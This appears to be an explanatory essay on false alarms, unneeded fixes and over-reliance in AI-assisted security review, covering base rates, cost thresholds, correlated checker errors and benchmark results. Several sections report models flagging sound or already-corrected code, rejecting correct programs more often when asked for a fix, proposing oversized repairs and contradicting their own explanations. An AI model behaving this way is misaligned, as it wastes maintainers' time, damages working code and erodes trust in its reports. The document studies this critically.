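# False alarms, unneeded fixes and over-reliance in AI-assisted security decisions

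## Findings, fixes and decisions in security work

Software companies, volunteer-run open-source projects and corporate security teams use AI systems to search code for vulnerabilities, sort security alerts and propose repairs. A vulnerability is a bug that lets an attacker cross a security boundary, for instance to read another user's files or take control of a machine. A finding is a claim that a particular piece of code or a particular event is a security problem, whether it comes from a tool, a model or a person. A false alarm, which research papers mostly call a "false positive", is a finding about something that is in fact sound or harmless. A missed flaw is a real problem that nobody reported, or that somebody reported and somebody else wrongly dismissed.

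The harm a false alarm does depends on what happens next. Several decisions lie between a finding and a change to a running system, and software now makes some of them.

### One finding, from detection to repair

In an invented example, a small network service keeps each visitor's display name in a 64-byte block of memory. A function called `store_name` copies the name into that block without checking its length, so a 200-byte name would overwrite the memory past the end of the block. This is a buffer overflow, which attackers have long used to crash programs or take them over. But only one other function calls `store_name`, and it rejects names longer than 50 bytes, so no overlong name reaches the copy.

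Detection comes first, and a machine often makes this decision alone. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven detection methods that together cover the main types. A static analyser checks code against rules written by people, without running the code. Two widely used analysers are CodeQL, which stores a program as a database and runs queries against it, and Semgrep, which looks for patterns of syntax. A large language model (LLM), trained on large amounts of text and code, can judge a function without such rules. It can therefore report faults that no rule covers, but it can also report faults on no firm basis. A coding agent, such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code, is a language model that can open files, run commands and edit code over many steps. Some products combine these types, using a model to write rules for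 an analyser or filter its warnings.

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that monitors an organisation's systems and responds to alerts. It works with events more than with code. Its software collects logs from computers and networks and raises an alert when something matches a detection rule or looks unusual.

Any of the code tools could flag `store_name`, especially one that sees the function and not its caller. Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, studied functions from the datasets most used in this field. More than 90% of them could not be judged vulnerable or safe without context from outside the function. One example crashes with a division by zero if a certain input is zero, and the function doesn't show whether its callers rule that input out. *Graph Is the Verifier* (2026) reports a lower share. A model, Claude Opus 4.8, judged that 99 of 138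 vulnerable functions (71.7%) needed evidence from outside the function. In 19% of those cases, the evidence concerned validation by the caller, as in the invented service. Because a model made these judgments, the exact share is less reliable than the broader finding, common to both studies, that most of the functions needed outside context.

A coding habit shared across a project can cause false alarms in the same way. In gpac, a multimedia project, CodeQL produced 6,345 warnings about pointers that might not hold a usable value. Li and colleagues trace 4,827 of them to the programmers' habit of leaving out a check because the functions they call already guarantee a usable value.

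The next step is to confirm the finding. This begins triage, which means deciding whether a finding is real, how serious it is and what happens to it next. The most convincing evidence is a proof of concept, a working demonstration that somebody can trigger the claimed vulnerability. For the invented service, a developer could send a 200-byte name and watch the caller reject it. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, require such a demonstration with every report. The kernel documentation's *Security bugs* states that an issue nobody can reproduce is not exploitable and so not a security bug. That claim is too strong, since one person's failed attempt does not show that nobody could succeed, but the rule is a sensible way to decide who has to do the work. *Raising the bar*, from the company behind the code-hosting site GitHub, similarly lets reporters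 use any tool but requires them to validate its output, and it holds the human researcher responsible for the report's accuracy.

The person who submits a finding may confirm it, or the maintainers responsible for the affected code may. A machine can also confirm findings. Li and colleagues had Codex label thousands of warnings as true or false, and 94.36% of the 621 labels they checked by hand were right. In a SOC, front-line analysts traditionally validate alerts. A majority of the 25 SOC practitioners interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) preferred a model that assists with triage to one that automates it. But the security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees reported that an LLM-based application there already triages some alerts, such as those about an account that logs in from two distant places within an implausibly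 short time.

If the finding is confirmed, somebody rates its severity, often as a score, based on how much harm the vulnerability could do and how easily. The first rating usually comes from the reporter or the tool, and the maintainers revise it. An organisation that runs the software then has reason to rate the flaw again, because it matters more on a payment server than on an isolated test machine.

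The choice of remedy is a separate decision, and "fix it" is one outcome among several. People can dismiss the finding, monitor the system, contain the danger by switching off a feature or isolating a machine, or accept the risk. Souppaya and Scarfone (2022), in *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning*, sort the responses to a real vulnerability into four groups:

- accept the risk, for instance because existing controls already block an attack or the possible harm is small;
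- mitigate it, by patching (installing a correction), disabling the vulnerable feature or putting a firewall in front of it;
- transfer part of the consequences, for instance to an insurer;
- avoid it, by uninstalling the software or retiring the machine.

The guide published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology describes patching and upgrading as the only responses that remove a vulnerability without also removing functions, and it urges organisations to stop postponing routine patches. But it acknowledges that immediate patching may be impossible because no patch exists yet, the machine can restart only in a monthly maintenance window, or a regulator must first certify the new version. It considers it infeasible to assess every new vulnerability individually and recommends planning responses in advance. In practice, the remedy may therefore follow a rule that somebody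 wrote months before the finding arrived.

The right choice for `store_name` is to dismiss the report, though this would be a mistake if the caller's check were missing. Abstention means leaving code or a system unchanged after examining it. Action bias is the tendency to intervene when abstention would be right. An organisation's ability to choose well between intervention and abstention depends as much on its method as on its temperament.

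A developer or a coding agent may then write the change, and a maintainer typically decides whether to accept it. In a SOC, the change may be locking an account or disconnecting a computer from the network. An analyst can do that by following a playbook, the written steps for a type of incident, or software can do it unaided. The practitioners Thurner and colleagues interviewed disagreed about letting software act unaided. One analyst called it too risky, while another considered delay more dangerous because an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day.

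Last, a person or a tool checks the change. Automated tests can do part of this, and so can the original demonstration, if it worked before the repair and fails afterwards. Monitoring should continue after installation because, as Souppaya and Scarfone warn, a patch can alter existing security settings and so create a new security problem while it solves the old one. The most obvious check, rerunning the demonstration, can't detect damage done by a repair for a false alarm. The 200-byte name didn't cause an overflow before `store_name` was changed, and it won't afterwards, whatever the repair did. Only testing everything else the service is supposed to do could expose the damage.

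### Four machine errors

Small changes to the invented service show four separate errors that people often group together as AI "false positives". Each has its own correct response.

| Machine error | What is true of the service | What the tool reports or does | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fault that does not exist | The caller rejects every name over 50 bytes | Reports an overflow open to any visitor | Dismiss the finding |
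| A real bug wrongly called a vulnerability | Someone mistyped the limit as 500, but only the administrator can enter names | Reports a security hole | Correct the limit as an ordinary bug |
| A real vulnerability rated too severe | The limit is 500 and any visitor can enter a name, but the worst result is a crash and a quick restart | Reports complete takeover of the server | Correct the limit, without an emergency |
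| A remedy that is unnecessary or too large | The limit is 500 and any visitor can enter a name | Rewrites the name-handling code and changes the storage format | Correct one number |

The boundary of the first error is less sharp than the table suggests. `store_name` lacks a length check, and if a programmer later adds a second caller that doesn't check the length, the overflow becomes real. Risse and colleagues borrow a relevant distinction from research on static analysis. A tool can report a manifest bug without assumptions about how other code calls the function, while a latent bug depends on the caller. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) treats findings about single functions the same way and labels them "potential" vulnerabilities. Reporting that `store_name` relies on its caller to check the length is therefore accurate and possibly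 useful, but reporting that an attacker can overflow the buffer is a false alarm.

SOC tools make the same kind of mistake when they lack information about the organisation. A manager told Thurner and colleagues about a language model that kept flagging the nightly backups. Large encrypted transfers at night look like data theft, and the model had not been given the backup schedule.

A tool can read code correctly and still mistake an ordinary bug for a vulnerability if it misjudges the security boundary. Each project sets that boundary in a threat model, which states what the software protects against and what it leaves to others. *The Linux Kernel threat model*, a page of the Linux kernel documentation, lists many real problems that the developers don't treat as vulnerabilities, including crashes that only an all-powerful administrator can cause, bugs that need a maliciously crafted disk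 image, and missing argument checks with no immediate consequence. Many of these should still be fixed through the ordinary channels. The page also distinguishes vulnerabilities from weaknesses, which are bugs that help only an attacker who has already broken through somewhere else. According to the kernel's guidance on security bugs, most reports sent to the security team are about ordinary bugs that have been mislabelled. In *Documentation*, the note to a patch meant to define this distinction, Tarreau (2026) links a rise in such reports to automated tools.

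Other projects define vulnerabilities differently. GitHub's staff say that someone who copies a malicious repository has chosen to trust it, so they usually don't count harm from its code as a vulnerability. They describe many reports of such harm as well written and technically accurate. A tool that ignores GitHub's definition will still send reports that its staff close, even if the definition arguably suits GitHub.

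Exaggerated severity differs from both of these errors because the flaw does break a security boundary and the report overstates only the damage. The kernel developers complain that many AI-generated reports "go to great lengths inventing theoretical consequences", and they ask reporters to stick to verifiable facts, such as the exact privilege a user would gain. GitHub now treats a report as incomplete if it describes what a flaw "could lead to" without showing it.

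A tool can identify a fault correctly and still propose a larger fix than the fault needs, so its record at finding faults says little about its record at repairing them. Researchers can partly distinguish accurate diagnosis from indiscriminate flagging with a paired test, which shows a model both the faulty and the corrected version of the same code. A model that reports the same fault in both has not recognised the correction. The test can expose reports of faults that do not exist, but not inflated severity ratings or excessive rewrites.

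Precision, the usual summary figure, has a similar limitation. It is the share of findings that are real, but "real" can mean a real bug or a real vulnerability, depending on who counts. A tool that found only harmless bugs in the kernel would have 100% precision if every bug counts and 0% if only vulnerabilities do. Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of examined items that are vulnerable or malicious. When the base rate is low, even a tool that seldom errs can produce mostly false alarms.

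### Two human errors

People add errors of their own through automation bias, the tendency to follow automated output, or the lack of a warning, without enough checking. Some act on wrong output, as when a developer accepts the finding about `store_name` and merges an agent's repair that silently cuts names short, or an analyst stops a backup because a model labelled it theft. Others relax because the tool reported nothing, as when a reviewer sees a clean scan and skips the caller, where someone has just mistyped the limit as 500.

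A lack of warnings from a tool can be very weak evidence that code is safe. Li and colleagues ran RepoAudit, a specialised detector built on a language model, on 50 known vulnerabilities in which a program fails to release memory. It produced no warnings, even after they replaced its model with the newer GPT-5.4, because it did not recognise the functions that these projects use to reserve and release memory. Once the researchers supplied a list of those functions, it found 24 of the 50.

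The SOC practitioners Thurner and colleagues interviewed were moving towards this second worry. False alarms dominate conventional SOC work, but as the practitioners handed more tasks to language models, their concern shifted to attacks that over-reliant analysts would miss. A team that learns to distrust a noisy tool acts on fewer false alarms but also dismisses more true ones. Similarly, the kernel developers report in their guidance on security bugs that overloaded maintainers sometimes have to ignore AI-assisted reports because so many are poor or inaccurate. Correct reports can then go unread too.

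## Base rates and the cost of each kind of error

Suppose a tool scans 10,000 functions, of which 20 are vulnerable. It flags 90% of the vulnerable functions and 2% of the sound ones. That gives 18 real findings and, because there are 9,980 sound functions, about 200 false alarms. About 8% of the 218 flagged functions are therefore vulnerable.

### Precision and the base rate

Three numbers determine that 8%. One is the base rate, *b*, here 0.2%. The detection rate, *d*, is the share of vulnerable functions that the tool flags, and the false-alarm rate, *f*, is the share of sound functions that it flags. Real findings then make up *b* × *d* of all functions and false alarms make up (1 − *b*) × *f*, which gives:

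precision = (*b* × *d*) / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

This is a form of Bayes' rule, which converts the probability of a flag given a vulnerability into the probability of a vulnerability given a flag. For the scan, it gives 0.0018 / (0.0018 + 0.01996), or 8.3%.

The scan's false-alarm rate is 2%, yet 92% of its findings are false. Papers use "false-alarm rate" for both quantities. For example, Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, give a rate of 90% for a static analyser at the Chinese company Tencent, meaning that 90% of its warnings were false.

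*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies this reasoning to software that watches computers for signs of attack. People commit the base-rate fallacy when they judge a positive result by the accuracy of the test and ignore how rare the condition is. In Axelsson's example, a medical test is right 99% of the time and one person in 10,000 has the disease, so a patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

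For the computer case, Axelsson imagined a site with a couple of dozen users, whose machines write 1,000,000 log records a day. Two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, make the base rate 2 in 100,000. A detector that caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged one harmless record in 100,000 would have a precision of 66%. If it caught only 70% of intrusions, with the same false-alarm rate, precision would fall to 58%. If it caught every intrusion but wrongly flagged one harmless record in 1,000, precision would fall to about 2%. Axelsson concluded that a detector's usefulness depends mainly on how well it suppresses false alarms, and much less on how many attacks it recognises.

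Axelsson then compared his requirement with the few published tests. Detectors that flag any unusual behaviour had false-alarm rates far above it, while some detectors that look for the marks of known attacks came close. Those results are more than 25 years old and are weak evidence about current products. The formula is still valid, but an accurate result requires an accurate base rate, and Axelsson acknowledged that his was subjective. Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, took theirs from a 1998 test meant to simulate the traffic of a US Air Force base, with 43 attempted intrusions in 660,000 sessions. That simulated rate is about 7 in 100,000, the same order of magnitude as Axelsson's guess.

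A base rate also depends on the unit being counted. The invented scan has a base rate of 0.2% if one counts functions and 100% if one counts projects, because the only project it covers contains vulnerabilities. Readers therefore learn little from a claim that a tool is "80% precise" unless they know what it counted and how common the vulnerable items were.

Many test sets for vulnerability detectors contain equal numbers of vulnerable and sound functions, which makes precision look much higher than it would be in use. *AEGIS* (2026) uses a set with 435 of each and points out that a program that labelled every function vulnerable would score 50% precision on it. On the invented scan, the same program would score 0.2%. *SAGA* (2026) illustrates the effect with a detector that catches 90% of vulnerable locations and wrongly flags 20% of sound ones. Its precision is 82% when half the locations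 are vulnerable and 33% when a tenth are. At the scan's base rate of 0.2%, it would be below 1%.

The base rate also makes a clean result look more impressive than it is. Only two of the roughly 9,780 functions that the tool doesn't flag are vulnerable, so a vendor could advertise that an unflagged function has a 99.98% chance of being sound. Most of that figure comes from the rarity of vulnerabilities, since a tool that never flagged anything would reach 99.8%.

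### What a second check adds

A second check that keeps 90% of the real findings and 10% of the false alarms would reduce the 218 findings to about 16 real ones and 20 false alarms, raising precision to about 45%. If the second checker shares the first one's mistakes, it might keep 60% of the false alarms instead. That would leave 120 false alarms alongside the 16 real findings, and precision would rise to only about 12%.

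Before the scan, the odds that a given function is vulnerable are 1 to 499. The tool is 45 times as likely to flag a vulnerable function as a sound one (90% against 2%), so a flag multiplies the odds by 45, to about 1 to 11. The first version of the second check multiplies them again by 9 (90% against 10%), but the version that shares mistakes multiplies them by only 1.5 (90% against 60%).

The relevant multiplier is the one for functions the first tool has already flagged, and testing the second checker separately doesn't measure it. Suppose the second checker flags 10% of sound functions overall, or 998 of the 9,980. If its errors are independent of the first tool's, it will flag about 20 of the first tool's 200 false alarms. With the same overall false-alarm rate, it could flag 120 of them if both tools make errors on the same kinds of code.

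This is why independence matters more than the number of checks. If five more checkers share exactly the same misconceptions, they keep the same 120 false alarms and precision stays at 12%. Even if each new checker removed 40% of the remaining false alarms and lost 10% of the remaining real findings, it would take six such checks in all to pass the 45% precision that one independent check achieved, and those six would discard nearly half of the 18 real findings.

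*Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) measured the correlation between errors in another field. It studied GRPO, a training method in which a model answers each question several times. A small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, gave eight answers per question, and the errors of the verifier that marked them had a correlation of 0.53 within each group of eight. A standard formula converts *n* judgements with correlation *r* into *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) independent ones, so the eight judgements were equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones. At the same correlation, even a thousand judgements would be equivalent to fewer than two.

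Buying the second model from a different company may help less than expected. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did more accurate models, even when their makers and designs differed. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) is more encouraging. It examined questions on which the model Qwen2.5-14B kept making the same error, and found that Llama3.1-70B, from another company, consistently made that error on only 9.6% of them.

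The two results are compatible because they measure different things. Kim and colleagues looked only at cases where both models had failed, but a filter's value depends on how often the second model fails when the first has. The 9.6% is closer to what a security team needs, but it comes from one pair of models answering general questions. Neither study gives a figure for findings about code.

Using different evidence is a more dependable way to make a second check independent. A second model that sees only the first section's `store_name` function, and not the caller that checks the length, will probably repeat the first model's false alarm, even if a different company built it. A check that includes the caller, or tests the code with an overlong name, can also fail, but for different reasons. Du and colleagues' results fit this explanation. With a plain prompt, models let through 48–74%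 of Tencent's false alarms, but only 2–6% when a program first extracted the conditions under which the suspect line could run. The second method also wrongly dismissed fewer of the real bugs, 12–25% compared with 16–38%.

A checker that keeps too many false alarms may be approving nearly everything rather than sharing the first tool's errors. *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about medical images, describes a way to distinguish the two. Six models each judged wrong answers from all six, making 122,364 judgements in total. The study estimated whether each model accepted its own errors more readily than other models' errors, after allowing for its general leniency. A security team could run a similar test by giving a checker known false alarms from several tools. A checker that accepts too many from every tool needs stricter instructions, while one that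 does so only for the first tool needs replacing.

### When a finding justifies action

What to do with a finding depends on the consequences of being wrong as well as on precision. An 8% chance of a burglar is enough reason to check the door, but hardly enough to justify major damage to the house. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) states the general principle of choosing the option with the lowest expected cost given the probabilities.

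Let *p* be the probability that a finding is real, *C1* the cost of acting needlessly and *C2* the cost of leaving a real problem in place. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C1*, because it wastes *C1* if the finding is false. Leaving things alone has an expected cost of *p* × *C2*. Acting is cheaper when (1 − *p*) × *C1* is less than *p* × *C2*, which rearranges to:

act when *p* > *C1* / (*C1* + *C2*)

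If a needless repair counts as a loss of 1 unit and an unrepaired vulnerability as a loss of 9, the threshold for acting on a finding is 10%. Before the second check, the scan's 218 findings have a precision of 8.3%, just below the threshold. Repairing them all would waste about 200 units, while ignoring them all would lose 162 (18 vulnerabilities at 9 each). An independent check raises precision to 45%, well above the threshold, so the team should repair the 36 findings that remain. The total loss is then 36 units, 20 from needless repairs and 16 from the two or so real vulnerabilities that the check wrongly discarded. A check that shares the first tool's mistakes raises precision to 12%, which still justifies repairing the remaining findings, but the total loss is 136 units. Compared with ignoring every finding, the independent check reduces the loss by 126 units and the other check reduces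 it by 26.

Those savings limit what the check may cost. *Derivation of No Treat-Test and Test-Treat Probability Thresholds* (Kohn, 2009) analyses the same problem for a doctor who can treat a patient, send the patient home or order a test first, and it includes the cost of the test. Averaged over 218 findings, the savings from the independent check justify it if it costs less than about 0.58 units per finding, a little over half the cost of a needless repair. For the check with shared mistakes, the limit is 0.12 units per finding.

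The rule makes several assumptions, and security work strains most of them.

It assumes that *p* is right for the finding at hand. The scan's 8.3% is an average, and a finding with a working demonstration is much more likely to be real than one based on a suspicious-looking line. A team that can tell these two kinds apart should act on some of the 218 findings before the second check, even though the average is below 10%.

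The threshold formula also assumes that correct decisions cost nothing, which is false for repairs. If a repair costs 1 unit whether or not the flaw is real, the threshold rises from 10% to 1/9, or about 11%, and the result of the check with shared mistakes is less than a percentage point above it. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* gives a medical cost table that includes the cost of correct treatment. A detected and treated disease costs 15, an undetected one costs 95, and a needless intervention costs 5. *C2* should then be replaced by the reduction in cost from treatment, 95 − 15 = 80, which raises the threshold from 5% to 5.9%. These corrections are small, but they become large when a repair costs nearly as much as the harm it prevents.

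The costs are harder to estimate. Ulvila and Gaffney include the slowdown for users during an investigation in the cost of a false alarm, and they advise organisations to estimate costs from their own experience because industry surveys are a poor substitute. Their model assumes that a response is immediate and effective. A patch that only partly works, or breaks something else, would need a higher threshold. So would a repair that uses up the week's only maintenance window, because the rule doesn't account for other findings.

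Finally, the rule covers only two options, but teams usually have more. They can also watch a system for a day or switch off one feature, and each option has its own drawbacks and threshold. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" for intrusion alarms because acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring them all makes the detector useless.

### The case for a sensitive first stage

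Some detectors should produce mostly false alarms. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, uses this idea to explain why pain, coughing and anxiety so often occur when nothing is wrong. These responses do little harm and a missed danger could be fatal, so a well-regulated body produces many false alarms. This matches the threshold for acting, which approaches zero as *C2* grows.

Ulvila and Gaffney applied this to intrusions, assuming that missing one costs 500 times as much as responding to a false alarm. At the base rate of the Air Force simulation, Bayes' rule gives a precision of about 24% for one of their detectors at its best setting. Responding to every alarm is still right, even though about three in four are false, because a response is worthwhile whenever the probability of an intrusion exceeds 0.2%. Nearly all the remaining expected cost comes from the 28% of intrusions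 that the detector misses. With two independent detectors of this quality, the best policy was to respond when either raised an alarm, which cut the expected cost by more than two-thirds. When intrusions were much rarer, the best policy was to respond only when both did. The base rate and the costs therefore determine whether to respond to either detector or to wait for both.

*Stealthy Sensor Attacks on IoT-Enabled Model Predictive Control of Perishable-Goods Production* (2026) has a security case where false alarms really are cheap. The defence reacts to a suspected attack by cutting off one of three sensors. In one experiment a lower alarm threshold raised false alarms from about 1.5% to 5% of runs, and raised detection of one type of attack from 29% to 53%. Cutting off a sensor needlessly added 1–4% to the running cost, whereas one kind of undetected attack added 62–75%. (Some other attacks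 did little harm, so even here the argument depends on which attack one fears.)

For code, the best argument for letting the first stage report freely is that a later check can discard a false alarm but can't restore a vulnerability that the first tool never flagged. This makes sense if the later check is fast and inexpensive, as a machine check can be. Du and colleagues measured 2 to 110 seconds and at most 12 cents per warning for a machine check, while a person needed 10 to 20 minutes. At the upper figures, checking the scan's 218 findings would cost about $26 by machine and take a person about 73 hours.

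*LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* measures the burden of reviewing findings as "overhead", the average number of findings a reviewer examines for each known vulnerability confirmed. Without a second check, the scan's overhead is 12. At 20 minutes a finding, that is four hours of reading per vulnerability. An independent check reduces the overhead to a little over 2, or about 45 minutes.

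Suppose the team now makes its first tool more sensitive. It flags 95% of the vulnerable functions (19) instead of 90% (18), but it also flags 10% of the sound ones instead of 2%. One reviewer has 40 hours, enough to check 120 findings, and reads the flagged functions in random order without making mistakes.

| Second check | Original tool: hours to read everything | Original tool: vulnerabilities confirmed in 40 hours | More sensitive tool: hours to read everything | More sensitive tool: vulnerabilities confirmed in 40 hours |
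|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73 | 10 | 339 | 2 |
| Shares the tool's mistakes (keeps 60% of false alarms) | 45 | 14 | 205 | 3 |
| Independent (keeps 10% of false alarms) | 12 | 16 | 39 | 17 |

With an independent check, the more sensitive tool's findings just fit into the reviewer's week and yield about one more vulnerability. This takes 27 extra hours, which is reasonable if the flaw would have done more damage than those hours are worth. Without a check, the more sensitive tool finds more vulnerabilities, but the team confirms only two instead of ten because the reviewer runs out of time with almost 900 findings unread. Adding reviewers would solve the problem, but it would take about 266 extra hours to gain the one additional vulnerability. A check that shares the tool's mistakes is hardly better than no check, and it may be the most dangerous of the three arrangements because a team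 with a second check is likely to think a noisy first stage is acceptable.

The table's figures also hold only if the reviewer reads the hundredth false alarm as carefully as the first. Axelsson doubted that people do. He expected low precision to teach security officers to ignore alarms even when there were few enough to investigate them all, and he thought most operators would stop trusting a device well before half its alarms were false. He based this on studies of people who run power stations, mills and ships, as he had no experiments from computer security. If he was right, the cost of a false alarm includes some real findings that the reviewer later misses, and *C1* rises with each false alarm the reviewer has already read.

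## Tests of whether models report faults in sound code

The invented scan flagged 2% of sound functions. To measure this rate for a real model, researchers need code that they know is sound. They also need vulnerable code, because a model that labels everything sound never raises a false alarm. The two kinds of code have to look alike. If the vulnerable functions were all long and the sound ones all short, a model could score well by using length alone.

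### Pairs of vulnerable and corrected functions

A paired test gives the model a vulnerable function and its repaired version, which serves as the sound code. The model should flag only the vulnerable one. PrimeVul, a dataset from *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (2024), has 5,480 such pairs in C and C++. Its creators merged older collections of security fixes from open-source projects. Because a fix often changes functions that were never vulnerable, they kept a function only if the fix changed no other function or the US National Vulnerability Database pointed to it. The two versions in a pair share at least 80% of their text.

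For each pair, the model can flag only the vulnerable version, which is correct, or it can flag both versions, neither, or only the corrected one. In the original tests, GPT-4 was correct on 12.9% of pairs when asked to reason step by step. It flagged both versions in 54.3% of pairs and neither in 24.5%. The older GPT-3.5 mostly missed the flaws, flagging neither version in 83.5% of pairs.

*A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (Cichoń and Dmitruk, 2026) tested 68 newer models on 1,000 pairs, using the same prompt for all of them and taking the majority of three answers. The table shows four of the models. Its last column, the false-alarm rate, is the sum of the two results in which the model flagged the corrected version.

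| Model | Flagged only the vulnerable version (correct) | Flagged both | Flagged neither | Flagged only the corrected version | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4% | 53.0% | 17.9% | 3.7% | 56.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1.9% | 55.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1% | 81.9% | 5.1% | 1.9% | 83.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 10.2% | 41.1% | 45.3% | 3.4% | 44.5% |

GPT-5.2 has the highest F1 score of the four, at 0.67, but a model that flagged every function in this test would also score 0.67. F1 combines precision and the detection rate, and many papers on vulnerability detection report little else. Across six sets of pairs and seven models, F1 correlated strongly with the share of pairs in which a model flagged both versions (0.86) and hardly at all with the share of pairs it got right (0.16).

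The share of correct pairs can mislead too. A model that flags functions at random with probability *p* will flag only the vulnerable version in *p* × (1 − *p*) of pairs, and only the corrected version equally often. Flagging by coin toss therefore gets 25% of pairs right, a higher share than 65 of the 68 models achieved, but also gets 25% backwards. Cichoń and Dmitruk subtract the share of backwards pairs from the share of correct ones. The result equals the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, and it is zero for any model whose flags don't depend on which version it is shown. Grok 4.3 scored 22 percentage points, Opus 4.8 scored 16 and GPT-5.2 scored 9. For 37 of the 68 models, the result was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Seven open models that their developers had tuned for security work did no better, scoring between −3 and 4.

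In the invented scan, a flag multiplied the odds of a vulnerability by 45. By the same calculation, a flag from Opus 4.8 multiplies the odds by 1.3, because the model flagged 71% of the vulnerable versions and 55% of the corrected ones. A flag from GPT-5.2 multiplies them by 1.1.

The 55% rate at which Opus 4.8 flags corrected functions does not apply to all sound code. Corrected functions are unusually difficult because they handle the same dangerous operation as the vulnerable version and often differ by only one added check. Most functions in a project are less suspicious. The test does show that once a model finds a piece of code suspicious, repairing the code seldom changes the model's answer. A team that uses such a model to confirm its own fixes should expect it to reject many that work.

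Newer models have improved on this less than one might expect. The seven main models in the 2026 study got 7–18% of PrimeVul's own pairs right, a range that includes GPT-4's result from 2024. Cichoń and Dmitruk know of only one published result far above this. A system of several cooperating models first worked out what the code was supposed to do, then got 64% of 435 PrimeVul pairs right.

The functions may contain more usable information than the models' answers reflect. Cichoń and Dmitruk compared the answers of six open models with those of a simple classifier trained on the models' internal activations. The models' answers favoured the vulnerable version of a pair 50–57% of the time, compared with about 81% for the classifier. On pairs of nearly equal length, classifiers of this kind still had a median of 78%. I would not make much of this, because they did little better than chance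 when the fix had removed code, and so may mostly have learned that security fixes add lines.

### Asking for an explanation and a fix

The prompt can change a model's false-alarm rate as much as the choice of model does. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) tested this on over 700 ordinary programming exercises from three public collections, HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs. They paired a correct short Python program with a buggy one for each exercise. Five models judged whether each program did what its description required, without running it, under three prompts. One prompt asked only for a yes or no, another also asked for a short explanation, and the longest asked for an explanation and a corrected program if the answer was no.

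Jin and Chen treat correctness as the positive result, so their "false negative" is a false alarm and their "false positive" is a missed flaw. The table shows the share of correct programs that each model rejected.

| Model | HumanEval: verdict only | HumanEval: with explanation | HumanEval: with explanation and fix | MBPP: verdict only | MBPP: with explanation | MBPP: with explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
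| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 35.9% | 74.1% | 87.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% | 34.7% | 35.1% | 39.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% | 58.5% | 55.7% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% | 74.7% | 91.9% | 88.2% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% | 60.9% | 47.8% | 74.3% |

GPT-4o's increase was the largest and is not typical. Asking for an explanation alone had mixed effects, and it reduced Mistral's false alarms. But asking for a fix raised false alarms for all five models on all three collections compared with the verdict-only prompt, though Gemini's rose by only 5 to 9 percentage points.

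The models had to give their verdict before the explanation and the fix, so the additional reasoning came too late to inform the verdict. The more likely cause is the request itself, which may suggest to the model that the code needs fixing.

Some of the rejections may be fair. Exercise descriptions can be ambiguous, and Jin and Chen acknowledge that a collection's "correct" program may follow only one of several reasonable readings. This ambiguity could partly explain the high rates on MBPP under every prompt, but not why the rates rose when the prompt changed, because the programs and descriptions stayed the same.

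On MBPP, GPT-4o accepted 19 buggy programs under the verdict-only prompt and almost none under the longest of the stricter prompts, but its false alarms rose from 184 to 451. That is at least 14 additional false alarms for each additional bug caught, which might be acceptable for code in a pacemaker. Half the programs in the test were buggy. If only one in 100 were, the same error rates would produce about 1,400 additional false alarms for each additional bug caught.

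Jin and Chen sorted the explanations for 4,190 false alarms by their main complaint. Nearly half (48.2%) claimed that the program's logic was wrong, often without giving an input on which it would fail. Another 14.1% relied on a requirement that wasn't in the description, 13.2% on a mistaken claim about a boundary (such as "less than" where the program needed "less than or equal to"), and 11.7% on a misreading of the description. Complaints about style or speed were rare, so the models mostly reported malfunctions that didn't exist. GPT-4o also gave 61 answers that contradicted themselves, and in 93% of these it rejected a program that its own explanation described as correct.

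The proposed fixes turned out to be useful evidence against the false alarms. Jin and Chen built a filter that steps in when a model rejects a program and supplies a fix. It runs both versions on the collection's own tests and on further tests that GPT-4o wrote from the description. What happens next depends on the results:

- If both versions pass and behave identically, the fix was unnecessary and the filter overturns the rejection.
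- If the original passes and the fix fails, the fix would have done damage, and the filter again overturns the rejection.
- If the original fails and the fix passes, the rejection stands.
- If both fail, the model judges again with the failed tests in view, up to twice, and an unresolved rejection stands.

On average across the five models, the filter reduced the share of correct programs wrongly flagged as faulty from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval, from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP and from 51.0% to 24.0% on QuixBugs. It also let through slightly more programs with bugs, typically 2.5 percentage points more on QuixBugs, where the tests are often shallow.

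This is a large improvement, but the filter could run the tests that come with each exercise, and a reviewer of new code often has no such tests. The correct programs also count as correct largely because they pass those tests. A vulnerable program usually passes ordinary tests, since an attacker exploits inputs that its developers never thought of. The same filter could therefore overturn a true finding about a buffer overflow. A version for security work would have to test both programs with an attack as well as ordinary inputs.

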